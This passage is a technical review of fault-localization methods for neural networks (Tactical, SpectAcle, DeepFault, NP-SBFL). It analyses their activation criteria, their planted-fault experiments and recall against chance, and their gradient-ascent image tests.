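| Persisting | Persistent activation | stays above h for a time D | yes | no | no |
| Persisting | Persistent top-m | stays among the m highest for a time D | yes | no | no |
| Changing | Positive differential | rises by more than h within a time D | no | yes | no |
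| Changing | Negative differential | falls by more than h within a time D | no | yes | no |
| Changing | Monotonic increase | rises without pause for a time D | no | no | yes |
| Changing | Monotonic decrease | falls without pause for a time D | yes | no | no |

The groups correspond to different kinds of control. Lyu and colleagues expect a persistently active neuron to contribute to a constant command, such as gentle braking for several seconds, and a sudden change in a neuron's output to accompany a brief command. They suggest that positive differential, which located the most planted faults, partly includes instant activation. The fading neuron is an exception because its output is high from the start and never rises.

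The user has to choose h, D and m. Lyu and colleagues tried windows of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds because their systems change behaviour in about a second. They tried m from 1 to 3 in layers of five neurons and from 3 to 5 in most of the larger networks. If m is too large, nearly every neuron is active in nearly every run, so the scores no longer distinguish between them.

At the threshold that worked best, normally 0 in a ReLU network, positive differential counts any rise in a neuron's output, however small. The window length should then hardly matter, because an output that rises over 1.5 seconds must also rise between two neighbouring time steps. Lyu and colleagues did find differences between window lengths, possibly because no neuron can meet the criterion if the violation starts before a full window has passed.

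### The effect of shorter failing runs

Tactical observes failing runs only until the violation, so a neuron has more time to become active in passing runs. Since all eight criteria require something to happen at least once, a harmless neuron will tend to be active in more of the passing runs.

For example, suppose runs last 50 seconds and all violations start at 10 seconds. A neuron meets the criterion at random moments, on average once every 20 seconds. The chance that it does so at least once in t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/20), which is 39% for 10 seconds and 92% for 50. The table gives the expected scores for this neuron and three others:

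| Neuron | Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about once a second | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Harmless, about every 20 seconds | 39% | 92% | 0.30 |
| Harmless, about every 200 seconds | 5% | 22% | 0.18 |
| Suspect, every 10 seconds in failing runs and every 20 in passing ones | 63% | 92% | 0.41 |

The three harmless neurons should all score 0.50, but only the one that is always active does. The suspect neuron is active twice as often in failing runs as in passing runs, yet it ranks below that harmless neuron. Under these conditions, the ranking partly measures how often a neuron is active overall.

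The distortion is greatest for criteria that neurons rarely meet. A low threshold and a short window make a criterion easier to meet, so most neurons meet it early in every run. This may be one reason low thresholds and short windows usually worked best in the experiments.

The size of the effect also depends on the requirement. The experiments also include a steam condenser, whose pressure has to stay within limits from 30 to 35 seconds. No violation can start before 30 seconds, so failing and passing runs are almost equally long. The cruise control requirements apply from the beginning, so a violation can start much earlier.

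Tactical has no correction for this. A simple one would be to cut each passing run at the violation time of a randomly chosen failing run, so that both groups had the same range of lengths. Kanwal and colleagues' method for robot arms doesn't have this problem because it counts every attempt in full. Each attempt has 80 recorded positions, the maximum for the task. But the counts then include movements the robot made after the attempt had gone wrong.

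### SpectAcle and forward impact

SpectAcle scores weights because repair tools can change them directly. The SpectAcle paper reports 200 weights for a network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons. That is the number of connections between the hidden layers, so the count apparently excludes the weights from the inputs and those into the output neuron.

At every time step, SpectAcle computes each weight's forward impact, a measure of its influence on the current command. The calculation adapts that of Arachne, the repair tool for classifiers, and has two parts. The first is the weight's share of the total input to its neuron. The second is the gradient of the command with respect to the neuron's output, which tells how strongly the command responds to that neuron:

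```
share          = w · x / (sum of |w · x| over all weights into the neuron)
forward impact = |share · gradient|
```

Here w is the weight and x is the output of the neuron it comes from. Consider a neuron with three incoming weights and a gradient of −1.5, so that a small increase in its output lowers the acceleration by 1.5 times as much:

| w | x | w · x | Share | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
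| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The absolute values in the formula mean that a weight can have a large impact whether it raises or lowers the acceleration.

A weight can have forward impact even when its neuron is silent. If the neuron in the example uses ReLU and has a bias of −1, its weighted sum z is −0.2 and its output is 0. The forward impacts stay the same, because neither the shares nor the gradient with respect to the neuron's output depends on whether z is positive. Forward impact, unlike activation or relevance, can therefore help find weights that wrongly keep a neuron silent. But it overstates the influence of these weights at that moment, since a very small change to any of them would leave the output at 0 and the command unchanged.

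Most weights have some impact on most commands, so SpectAcle counts only the m weights with the greatest impact in each layer as active. Lyu and colleagues tested five values of m, between 10% and 50% of the number of weights that ever have a positive impact. The two lowest values worked best, and all five did better than counting every weight with a positive impact.

### Counting time steps

Tactical adds 1 to a neuron's counts per run, while SpectAcle adds to a weight's counts at every time step. A weight can therefore be active for part of a run and inactive for the rest. The SpectAcle paper illustrates this with two weights in a single layer and m = 1. The table gives their forward impacts in two runs, the second of which fails at the third step:

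| Run | Weight | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | w1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Passing | w2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failing | w1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Failing | w2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | |

In the passing run, w1 has the greater impact in three steps and w2 in one, so a_p is 3 for w1 and 1 for w2. In the failing run, w2 has the greater impact in all three steps. SpectAcle multiplies the counts from this run by 4/3, the full length divided by the length up to the violation, so that both runs contribute equally. After scaling, a_f is 4 for w2 and 0 for w1, and n_f is 0 for w2 and 4 for w1. The Jaccard scores are 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 for w2 and 0 for w1. Without the scaling, w2 would score 0.75.

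Counting steps removes the distortion described for Tactical. A harmless weight that is active in 5% of the steps of every run, short or long, gets a Tarantula score of 0.50. The scaling prevents runs with late violations from counting more than runs with early ones.

The scores are still distorted in another way, because failing runs contain only the early part of the drive. Suppose a harmless weight is active only for the first 10 seconds of every run, while the car gets up to speed. If runs last 50 seconds and violations start at 10 seconds, the weight is active in all of the counted steps of failing runs but only 20% of those in passing runs. Its Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. Cutting the passing runs at matching times would solve this problem too.

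With SpectAcle, Kulczynski2 did best of the five formulas that Lyu and colleagues tried and Tarantula did worst, almost the reverse of their results with Tactical. They suggest that Kulczynski2 strikes the right balance between activity in failing and passing runs. Tarantula may also have done poorly because SpectAcle's stricter definition of activity leaves some weights active for only a few steps, which makes them more likely to get perfect Tarantula scores by chance.

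SpectAcle needs more computation than counting activations does, but the running time is modest for networks of this size. On average, running the 100 tests took about five minutes, and computing the impacts and scores took almost four more.

### Giving more weight to the last steps

A wrong command just before a violation seems more likely to have caused it than one long before. SpectAcle therefore has a second version, which gives the later steps of a failing run more weight. It multiplies each step's contribution by a Hamming window, a smooth curve from signal processing:

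```
window(t) = 0.54 − 0.46 · cos(π · t / end)
```

In a failing run, the weight of a step rises from 0.08 at the start to 1 at the violation. The last quarter of that period supplies 44% of the run's total contribution, and the first quarter supplies 6%. A larger scaling factor keeps the run's total contribution the same as before. All steps in passing runs count equally.

The window helps only if the controller makes its most important mistakes late. In the cruise control example, a controller that brakes too gently from the start might make them several seconds before the distance falls below 10.

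The last seconds before a violation are also unusual because the car is already too close. Suppose one weight is active only when the distance is short, and correctly makes the car brake. In failing runs, it is active for the last 2 of the 10 seconds before the violation. In passing runs, it is active for only 2 of the 50 seconds, when the car ahead comes close. Without the window, the weight is active 20% of the time in failing runs and 4% in passing ones, which gives a Tarantula score of 0.83. The window raises the 20% to 36% and the score to 0.90, even though the weight helps prevent violations.

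Despite this risk, the weighted version located planted faults better in 62.9% of the comparisons, and the unweighted version in 31.8%.

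## How often do the rankings find a fault that was planted?

A planted fault is a weight that an experimenter changes on purpose. The experimenter knows which neuron is faulty, so they can test a ranking by checking whether it returns that neuron. Lyu and colleagues ran two large experiments with planted faults on neural network controllers, one for Tactical, which ranks neurons, and one for SpectAcle, which ranks weights.

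### Planting the faults

For Tactical, Lyu and colleagues used four simulated systems: adaptive cruise control, a fuel controller for a car engine, a water tank and a steam condenser. Each system had two networks, with three or four hidden layers of 5 to 15 neurons. Cruise control and fuel control had two requirements each, which gives 12 pairs of a controller and a requirement. For each pair, Lyu and colleagues drew 100 tests from the range of possible inputs, and the original controller passed all of them. They then planted single faults as follows:

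```
for each weight in the network:
    repeat up to 20 times:
        set the weight to a random value between the lowest
            and the highest weight in the original network
        run the 100 tests
        if 10% to 90% of the tests fail:
            keep this faulty controller and go to the next weight
```

The researchers made controllers with two or three faults by merging controllers with fewer. They kept a merged controller only if it also failed 10% to 90% of the tests, and failed more of them than either original. This rules out controllers in which one fault cancels another. They ended up with 3,504 controllers: 532 with one fault, 1,750 with two and 1,222 with three. They used 716 of these to choose settings such as the activation threshold, and the other 2,788 to compare the rankings.

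The 10% to 90% rule ensures that every faulty controller has both failing and passing tests, which the formulas need. It also limits which weights can hold a planted fault, so the planted faults are not a random sample. The 12 pairs have 5,225 candidate weights, counting a network's weights twice if it has two requirements. Only 532 of them, about one in ten, produced a usable single fault. For the other weights, none of the values tried gave a failure rate in the required range. Many of these weights probably have too little influence to make even 10 of 100 runs fail.

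A changed weight is present in every test, so Tactical can find the faulty neuron only if that neuron's activity differs between passing and failing tests. If the change makes a neuron active whenever the car ahead brakes hard, and those are the runs that fail, the neuron gets a high score. But a neuron that the change makes active in every run gets a neutral Tarantula score of 0.50, even though it causes all the failures.

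### Recall and the chance level

Recall is the share of the faulty neurons that the ranking returns. A neuron counts as faulty if one of the weights leading into it has changed. Recall depends on the budget, the number of neurons returned, so Lyu and colleagues calculated it for every budget up to 20% of the neurons. Their final measure is the area under the recall-budget curve, which amounts to the average recall over these budgets.

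For example, suppose a network has 30 neurons that could be faulty. Two of them are, and the ranking puts these two in second and fifth place. The largest budget is six neurons:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Joining these points with straight lines and dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average recall of 0.50.

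The chance level follows from the same definition. If someone picks a share b of the neurons at random, each faulty neuron has a probability b of being among them. The expected recall is therefore b, however many faults there are. It rises in a straight line from 0 at a budget of 0% to 0.20 at a budget of 20%, and its average is:

```
(1 / 0.2) · ∫ b db, from b = 0 to b = 0.2
    = (1 / 0.2) · 0.02
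    = 0.10
```

This agrees with the experiment's random baseline, which scored between 0.099 and 0.102 on every pair. Lyu and colleagues repeated the random choice 200 times for each faulty controller and averaged the results. They left out the first hidden layer because they changed only weights between hidden layers and so never planted a fault there. That leaves 10 to 45 neurons per network, and the largest budget covers two to nine of them.

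Even a perfect ranking can't score 1, because a budget of one neuron can't include two faults and a budget of zero includes none. With 30 neurons, a ranking that puts all the faulty ones first would score 0.92 for one fault, 0.83 for two and 0.75 for three. In the smallest network, which has 10 neurons and a largest budget of two, the maximum score for three faults is 0.33.

### How Tactical did

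The table gives the recall on each pair for two of Tactical's eight activation criteria: positive differential, which is met when a neuron's output rises, and instant activation, which is met when its output is high at any moment. The last column gives the lowest and highest recall among all eight criteria. Every figure is an average over seven formulas.

| System | Hidden layers | Requirement | Positive differential | Instant activation | All eight criteria |
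|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 of 10 | distance and speed | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.165–0.199 |
| Cruise control | 4 of 10 | recovery within 5 s | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.084–0.111 |
| Cruise control | 3 of 15 | distance and speed | 0.243 | 0.208 | 0.180–0.243 |
| Cruise control | 3 of 15 | recovery within 5 s | 0.214 | 0.257 | 0.182–0.257 |
| Engine fuel | 3 of 15 | fuel mixture | 0.295 | 0.268 | 0.146–0.295 |
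| Engine fuel | 3 of 15 | recovery within 1.5 s | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.163–0.235 |
| Engine fuel | 4 of 15 | fuel mixture | 0.263 | 0.231 | 0.114–0.263 |
| Engine fuel | 4 of 15 | recovery within 1.5 s | 0.194 | 0.211 | 0.129–0.227 |
| Water tank | 3 of 5 | water level | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.117–0.173 |
| Water tank | 3 of 15 | water level | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.181–0.232 |
| Steam condenser | 4 of 10 | pressure | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.268–0.335 |
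| Steam condenser | 4 of 15 | pressure | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100–0.172 |
| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.200 | |

Positive differential was the best criterion on seven of the 12 pairs, and its average of 0.211 is about twice the chance level. The averages of the other criteria range from 0.168 for monotonic decrease to 0.200 for instant activation, so they all beat chance overall.

At these budgets, the ranking misses 79% of the faulty neurons on average, compared with 90% for a random choice. If recall rises in proportion to the budget, a developer who checks a fifth of the neurons would find about 42% of the faulty ones, compared with 20% by picking at random. Tarantula, the best formula in this experiment, would probably do somewhat better on its own, since the averages include weaker formulas.

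Lyu and colleagues report that all eight criteria beat the random baseline significantly, with a large effect size. The effect size is the difference between two methods divided by the spread of their results. Each random result averages 200 draws, so the random results hardly vary, which makes the effect size larger than it would be against single random picks. The recall figures give a better idea of the practical benefit.

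### Where Tactical did no better than chance

Tactical failed on two of the 12 pairs. For the cruise control network with four layers of 10, three criteria scored below chance on the recovery requirement, and the best of the eight reached only 0.111. For the larger condenser network, four criteria scored slightly below chance. Lyu and colleagues write that random selection ranks second or third from the bottom on these two pairs, but in their table it ranks fourth and fifth from the bottom.

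Ties probably caused the condenser result. Instant activation, positive differential and negative differential all score exactly 0.0997, although they define activity differently and each figure is an average over seven formulas. This would happen if every neuron met all three criteria in every run. All neurons would then tie under every formula, and the ranking would be the order in which the program lists them.

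Two other facts fit this explanation. No condenser run can fail before 30 seconds, so every neuron has plenty of time to meet an easy criterion. The two criteria that count only a layer's highest-output neurons scored about 0.17 on the same network. Not all neurons in a layer can be among the highest at once, so these criteria are more likely to distinguish between neurons.

A tied ranking can also score well by luck. On the smaller condenser network, instant activation and negative differential again have the same score, 0.2787, which is nearly three times the chance level. If all neurons were tied here too, the program's listing order must have placed the faulty ones near the top. This is plausible if most of the planted faults were in a few neurons, since the controllers with two and three faults reuse the faults from the single-fault controllers. Leaving out both condenser networks hardly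 changes the averages, which become 0.216 for positive differential and 0.202 for instant activation.

Lyu and colleagues don't report how many neurons were tied or how they ordered them, so this remains an inference. Counting the distinct hit spectra in each network would be an easy way to check it. A better rule for ordering tied neurons might not help much. When Henry and colleagues used program structure to break Ochiai's ties in simulated programs, the fault ranked first in only about one percentage point more of the cases. A criterion that gives neurons different spectra seems more promising.

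More tests can also separate neurons. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20, 40, 60 and 80 tests, using positive differential and Tarantula. Each increase up to 100 tests improved the results significantly, but all the effects were small.

Ties explain the cruise control result less well, because the criteria that scored below chance have different scores. A score of 0.085 suggests that the formulas tended to rank faulty neurons below sound ones. Tactical's shorter observation of failing runs can lower the score of a neuron that is only occasionally active. Weight changes that silence a neuron would have a similar effect. The same network scored 0.199 on the other requirement, so the problem depends on the requirement and the faults as well as the network.

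### How SpectAcle did

Lyu and colleagues tested SpectAcle on the same four systems, using 13 controller–requirement pairs. They drew new weights from a wider range, extending each end of the original range by half its value. For example, if the original weights ran from −2 to 3, a changed weight could be anywhere from −3 to 4.5. They planted up to five faults per controller and kept 6,067 faulty controllers: 574 with one fault, 1,887 with two, 1,471 with three, 1,195 with four and 940 with five.

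The measure is again average recall over budgets up to 20%, but the elements are weights. The chance level is still 0.10, and the random baseline, averaged over 100 repetitions, scored between 0.097 and 0.111.

A second baseline counts every weight with any forward impact as active, not only those with the greatest impact. Lyu and colleagues compare this baseline to DeepFault's use of activation, although the baseline measures weights rather than neuron outputs.

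The following table gives the results with the Kulczynski2 formula. Both methods give more weight to the last steps before a violation. SpectAcle uses its best setting, in which the number of active weights per layer is 20% of the number that ever have an impact.

| System | Hidden layers | Requirement | Faulty controllers | SpectAcle | Every weight with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3 of 10 | distance and speed | 467 | 0.209 | 0.097 |
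| Cruise control | 3 of 10 | recovery within 5 s | 712 | 0.307 | 0.210 |
| Cruise control | 3 of 15 | distance and speed | 534 | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| Cruise control | 3 of 15 | recovery within 5 s | 752 | 0.149 | 0.267 |
| Engine fuel | 3 of 15 | fuel mixture | 447 | 0.224 | 0.166 |
| Engine fuel | 3 of 15 | recovery within 1.5 s | 584 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
| Engine fuel | 4 of 15 | fuel mixture | 427 | 0.367 | 0.261 |
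| Engine fuel | 4 of 15 | recovery within 1.5 s | 515 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| Steam condenser | 4 of 10 | pressure | 159 | 0.346 | 0.221 |
| Steam condenser | 4 of 15 | pressure | 128 | 0.609 | 0.270 |
| Steam condenser | 1 of 3, recurrent | pressure | 27 | 0.604 | 0.131 |
| Water tank | 3 of 5 | water level | 477 | 0.233 | 0.175 |
| Water tank | 3 of 15 | water level | 838 | 0.314 | 0.170 |
| Average | | | | 0.308 | 0.192 |

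SpectAcle beat chance on all 13 pairs and averaged three times the chance level. It beat the activation baseline on 11 pairs, but on one cruise control pair the baseline found far more of the changed weights.

Two condenser networks with scores of about 0.6 raise the average, although they account for only 155 of the 6,067 faulty controllers. When every faulty controller is weighted equally, the average is 0.256 for SpectAcle and 0.193 for the activation baseline. Emphasising the last steps makes little difference at this setting, since the version without this emphasis averages 0.305 over the 13 pairs.

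Lyu and colleagues conclude that SpectAcle can detect most of the faults. The evidence for this is weak within a budget of 20%, because average recall exceeds one half on only two pairs, both condenser networks. The lists also contain many sound weights. In a network with 450 weights, a 20% budget gives a list of 90, so even a list that contains all of five faults has 85 sound weights. Lyu and colleagues average the share of sound weights over the budgets. For the larger water tank network, this average was 95.6%, compared with 97.1% for random selection, and even a perfect ranking would have had 84.9%.

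SpectAcle's advantage over Tactical is difficult to judge from the two averages. SpectAcle's figures come from its best formula, while Tactical's average includes seven formulas, some of them weak. Lyu and colleagues also chose SpectAcle's best setting and formula using the same controllers they report final results on, but tuned Tactical's settings on a separate group. Finding a particular weight is also a different task from finding the neuron it leads into.

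On the condenser network with four layers of 15 neurons, Tactical's main criteria did no better than chance, while SpectAcle had its highest score. The runs may therefore have contained useful evidence that is lost when each neuron is recorded only as a yes or no per run. However, Lyu and colleagues found only 11 weights in this network that gave a usable single fault for SpectAcle. They had to create the network's other faulty controllers by changing several weights directly, so the high score may depend on just a few weights.

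### Limits of planted faults

A result on 2,788 faulty controllers is less certain than one on 2,788 unrelated faults would be, because many of the controllers share faults. Tactical's 3,504 controllers come from eight networks and 532 single faults, which recur in many combinations. The same single fault can appear both in a controller used to choose the settings and in one used for the comparison.

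The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. If the planted faults are mostly in influential weights, a ranking could do better than chance just by favouring influential neurons. A stricter baseline would rank neurons by their influence in the original controller and ignore the test outcomes. Neither experiment includes one, so part of the advantage over chance could come from where the usable faults are.

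The planted faults also differ from those of a badly trained network. Each faulty controller has one to five changed weights, and its other weights keep values that passed every test. Poor training usually leaves many weights slightly wrong, so it may be impossible to identify a few faulty neurons. Lyu and colleagues also trained some poor controllers, but recall can't be calculated for them because nobody knows which of their neurons are faulty. Subtle faults are also missing, because a controller that fails only one test in 100 falls outside the 10% to 90% range. The failures a developer would face after thorough testing are probably this rare.

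Research on neural networks often uses artificial faults in place of real ones because few real faults are reproducible. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, explain that an artificial fault is useful when it is coupled to a real one, meaning that tests that expose the artificial fault are also likely to expose the real one. Lyu and colleagues kept the changed weights in or near the original range to make them realistic, but did not test for this coupling. For ordinary programs, Pearson and colleagues found that the order of fault localization techniques from best to worst on artificial faults did not hold for real ones.

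The networks are also very small. Those in Tactical have 15 to 60 hidden neurons, so a person could read through a list of a fifth of them. In a network with a million neurons, a fifth would be 200,000. Recall might be better or worse at that scale, and a useful ranking would have to find faults within a much smaller share of the neurons.

### Other tests with known faults

The original neuron rankings for classifiers have no comparable recall figures, because Eniser and colleagues did not plant any faults to test DeepFault.

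Sohn and colleagues argued in 2019 that nobody can compile a benchmark of the causes of a network's mistakes, because no one introduces those causes explicitly. They tested their repair tool, Arachne, on networks whose training they had stopped early, with accuracy on the training images still below 90%. Such networks make many mistakes, but there is no list of their faulty neurons. According to the Tactical paper, a later version of the Arachne study changed individual weights in classifiers, and Lyu and colleagues modelled their own faults on it. Arachne's results don't test the SBFL formulas, however, because it doesn't use them.

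Other benchmarks plant faults in the training set-up. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses 25 faulty models covering nine fault types, selected from 850 that the tool DeepCrime produced by making changes before training. The correct answer in such a benchmark is the faulty part of the set-up, such as a wrong setting, so a ranking of neurons can't contain it.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) comes closer to locating faults inside a network. It describes faults injected into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained a clean and a faulty copy five times each, with matching random seeds, and kept a fault only if it made a statistically significant difference. This rule can keep faults with much smaller effects than Tactical's rule does. Each fault is labeled with the faulty component,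 the affected layers and the severity, so researchers could use the labels to check whether a ranking points to the right layer, but not the right neuron.

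## Do inputs that excite the top-ranked neurons fool the network more than random choices do?

Eniser and colleagues had no planted faults to check DeepFault's lists against, so they altered correctly classified images to raise the outputs of the listed neurons and counted how often the network misclassified the altered images. They reasoned that exciting badly trained neurons should cause more mistakes than exciting randomly chosen ones, because it should send bad information through the network.

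### Altering an image

The alteration is a single step of gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neurons' outputs and leaves the weights as they are:

```
for each correctly classified image:
    for each of the k neurons:
        compute the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels
    average the k gradients, pixel by pixel
    change in each pixel = average gradient · step,
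        but no more than d in either direction
    add the changes, keeping every pixel within its valid range
```

The step is 1 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 10 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. The limit d is 10% of the range. Suppose an MNIST pixel has a brightness of 0.95, and the gradients of two chosen neurons are 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4, which exceeds the limit, so the change is reduced to 0.1. That would take the pixel to 1.05, so its value is set to 1.

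The paper's MNIST figures suggest that the images often reached the limit, although the paper says they rarely did. The pixel changes in an image add up to about 41, and the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is about 1.99. If 410 pixels each changed by 0.1, the total would be 41 and the distance would be 0.1 · √410 ≈ 2.02. Most of the pixels that changed must therefore have changed by nearly the full 10%. This makes the comparison with random neurons fairer on MNIST, because all the images changed by about the same amount.

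### Results of the original experiment

For each formula and value of k, Eniser and colleagues altered 100 images, ten from each class. For the random baseline, they altered 500 images over five runs, choosing new neurons for each run. Altering one image took about 1 second for MNIST and 24 seconds for CIFAR-10, which may be why the samples are small.

The table gives the share of altered images that the network still classified correctly. The network had classified all of these images correctly before they were altered, so a lower share means the chosen neurons disturbed the network more. The CIFAR-10 networks also have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

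| Network | Fully connected hidden layers | k | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1 | 5 of 30 | 1 | 26% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| MNIST-1 | 5 of 30 | 10 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST-2 | 6 of 25 | 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 49% |
| MNIST-2 | 6 of 25 | 10 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST-3 | 8 of 20 | 1 | 16% | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| MNIST-3 | 8 of 20 | 10 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
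| CIFAR-1 | 4 of 128 | 10 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-2 | 2 of 256 | 10 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-3 | 1 of 512 | 10 | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

Most of the gaps on MNIST are far too large to come from the choice of images. With 100 images, a figure near 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The choice of network is a bigger source of uncertainty, because with k = 1 each figure depends on at most ten neurons, one per digit, in a single trained network.

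Eniser and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which pools the results of two groups, ranks them, and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They report that Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random choices on all six networks for every k, and that D* did so only on MNIST.

Two of these results are weaker than they sound. On MNIST-2 with k = 1, accuracy was 50% with D* and 49% with random neurons, so the difference must lie in the loss, which was 3.97 with D* and 2.78 with random neurons. The loss is the cost function computed on the altered images, and it rises when the network is confidently wrong.

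The other weak result is Ochiai's on CIFAR-3. With k = 10, the network misclassified 12% of Ochiai's images and 9% of the random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With k = 50, the loss was 0.04 with Ochiai's neurons and 0.48 with random ones. Ochiai's neurons therefore disturbed the network less, so a significant difference there would count against Ochiai.

Tarantula's lead on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect larger changes to the images. The largest change to any pixel averaged 19.4 brightness levels with Tarantula and 11.6 with random neurons, and two other distance measures were 32% and 48% higher with Tarantula. Ochiai's images changed slightly less than the random ones on average, so larger changes are less likely to explain its large leads on CIFAR-1 and CIFAR-2.

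### Why random choices weaken as k grows

Inputs that excite randomly chosen neurons fooled the MNIST networks much less when more neurons were chosen. On MNIST-3, accuracy on these inputs rose from 39% with k = 1 to 87% with k = 10. With Ochiai's choices it rose only from 10% to 13%, so the gap grew from 29 to 74 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the method averages the gradients. One random neuron's output may rise when a pixel gets brighter and another's when it gets darker, so their gradients partly cancel. The average of ten unrelated gradients of equal size is about a third as large as each one. On MNIST the 10% limit kept the total change about the same, but its direction was no longer well suited to exciting any one neuron.

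Image changes that excite the top-ranked neurons cancel each other less than changes that excite random ones. When Eniser and colleagues altered MNIST images to excite only the top neuron, the outputs of 78% to 90% of the top ten also rose, depending on the formula. This can happen even if none of them is faulty, because neurons that respond to the same feature are active on the same images, so they get similar scores and rise together.

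The comparison with k = 1 avoids this problem because there is nothing to average. For larger k, a fairer baseline would use random groups of neurons whose outputs tend to rise together.

### Why D* did badly on CIFAR-10

Eniser and colleagues attribute D*'s poor results on CIFAR-10 to its tendency to select neurons in early layers, which they believe influence the network's output less than later ones do. On the MNIST networks, all three formulas mostly selected neurons in the deeper layers and did well.

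An experiment by Rashedi and Schupp partly supports this explanation. They excited the five neurons with the highest Ochiai scores in a chosen layer, using 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, and measured how often the network answered with a particular wrong class. In MobileNet-V3, a compact image classifier, this happened for 6.7% of the images when the neurons were in an early layer and 60.2% when they were in a much deeper one. In SqueezeNet, another compact classifier, the figures were 6.3% and 22.9%.

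However, a later experiment in the same paper used a layer about halfway through each network, measured by the number of weights and biases before it. MobileNet-V3 put only about 7% of the images in the chosen class, whether Rashedi and Schupp excited 10 neurons or 50. Depth therefore can't be the whole explanation. They also didn't try random neurons from the same layers, so their results don't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the score.

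D*'s neurons were also harder to excite. On CIFAR-10, the altered images raised the outputs of 65% to 81% of them, compared with 91% to 97% of the other two formulas' neurons. Some of D*'s neurons might have disturbed the network if the altered images had excited them.

If depth matters, the random neurons should come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. Eniser and colleagues say they made the two distributions across layers similar. But they report only one random baseline for each network and k, and on CIFAR-3 a single baseline can't match both D*'s early layers and Tarantula's later ones. If its neurons fell between the two, the baseline was too weak a comparison for Tarantula and too strong for D*.

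### A second run with new networks

When Hashemifar and colleagues reran DeepFault on new networks, they kept the original layer sizes, step sizes and limit. They altered every test image that a network classified correctly, between 7,066 and 9,631 per network, so the choice of images hardly affects their figures. They did not include a random baseline. The table compares their accuracy figures with those of the original experiment:

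| Network | k | Tarantula, original | Tarantula, repeat | Ochiai, original | Ochiai, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1 | 1 | 26% | 38% | 16% | 54% |
| MNIST-1 | 10 | 23% | 57% | 20% | 68% |
| MNIST-2 | 1 | 30% | 44% | 20% | 49% |
| MNIST-2 | 10 | 40% | 72% | 23% | 69% |
| MNIST-3 | 1 | 16% | 62% | 10% | 56% |
| MNIST-3 | 10 | 13% | 80% | 13% | 78% |
| CIFAR-1 | 10 | 20% | 42% | 16% | 48% |
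| CIFAR-2 | 10 | 47% | 63% | 47% | 62% |
| CIFAR-3 | 10 | about 62% | 93% | 88% | 99% |

In every row of the repeat's results, the top-ranked neurons disturbed the network less than they had in the original experiment. On MNIST-3 with k = 1, they lowered accuracy less than the original's random neurons, which had reduced it to 39%. Accuracy also rose between k = 1 and k = 10 on all three MNIST networks, as it had for random neurons in the original. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ, and the repeat had no random baseline, so its results can't show whether DeepFault beat chance.

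The activation function may explain part of the difference. The original networks used leaky ReLU and the new ones used ReLU. An inactive ReLU neuron has a gradient of 0, so a small change to the pixels can't excite it, while an inactive leaky ReLU neuron still has a small gradient to follow.

This doesn't explain the result for Ochiai on CIFAR-3, where accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.6% for all three values of k. Hashemifar and colleagues found that all the altered images activated the chosen neurons. These neurons may be active for most images and have little effect on the answer.

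### The pathway results

Hashemifar and colleagues excited the neurons chosen by NP-SBFL, their pathway method, with both ordinary gradient ascent and their multi-stage version, which works layer by layer. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% for the multi-stage version with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai, DeepFault's best formula by this measure.

The rate appears to be the share of *misclassified* images that activated the chosen neurons. Averaging those shares over the six networks and three values of k reproduces both published figures to within 0.01 percentage points. The rate can't be the share of altered images that fooled the network, though its name suggests that, because it is 100% for DeepFault with Ochiai on CIFAR-3, where the network misclassified fewer than 1% of the images.

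The next table shows this rate alongside the share of altered images that the networks misclassified. All figures are averages calculated from Hashemifar and colleagues' results.

| Method | Formula | Misclassified, all networks | Misclassified, CIFAR-10 only | Fault detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | Tarantula | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| DeepFault | Ochiai | 28% | 21% | 90% |
| Pathway, ordinary ascent | Tarantula | 39% | 39% | 67% |
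| Pathway, ordinary ascent | Ochiai | 41% | 39% | 61% |
| Pathway, multi-stage ascent | Tarantula | 67% | 68% | 97% |
| Pathway, multi-stage ascent | Ochiai | 73% | 79% | 61% |

DeepFault with Ochiai fooled the networks least often but had the second-highest fault detection rate. The multi-stage version with Ochiai fooled them most often but had one of the lower rates. A neuron active on nearly every image will have a high fault detection rate even if it has nothing to do with the mistakes.

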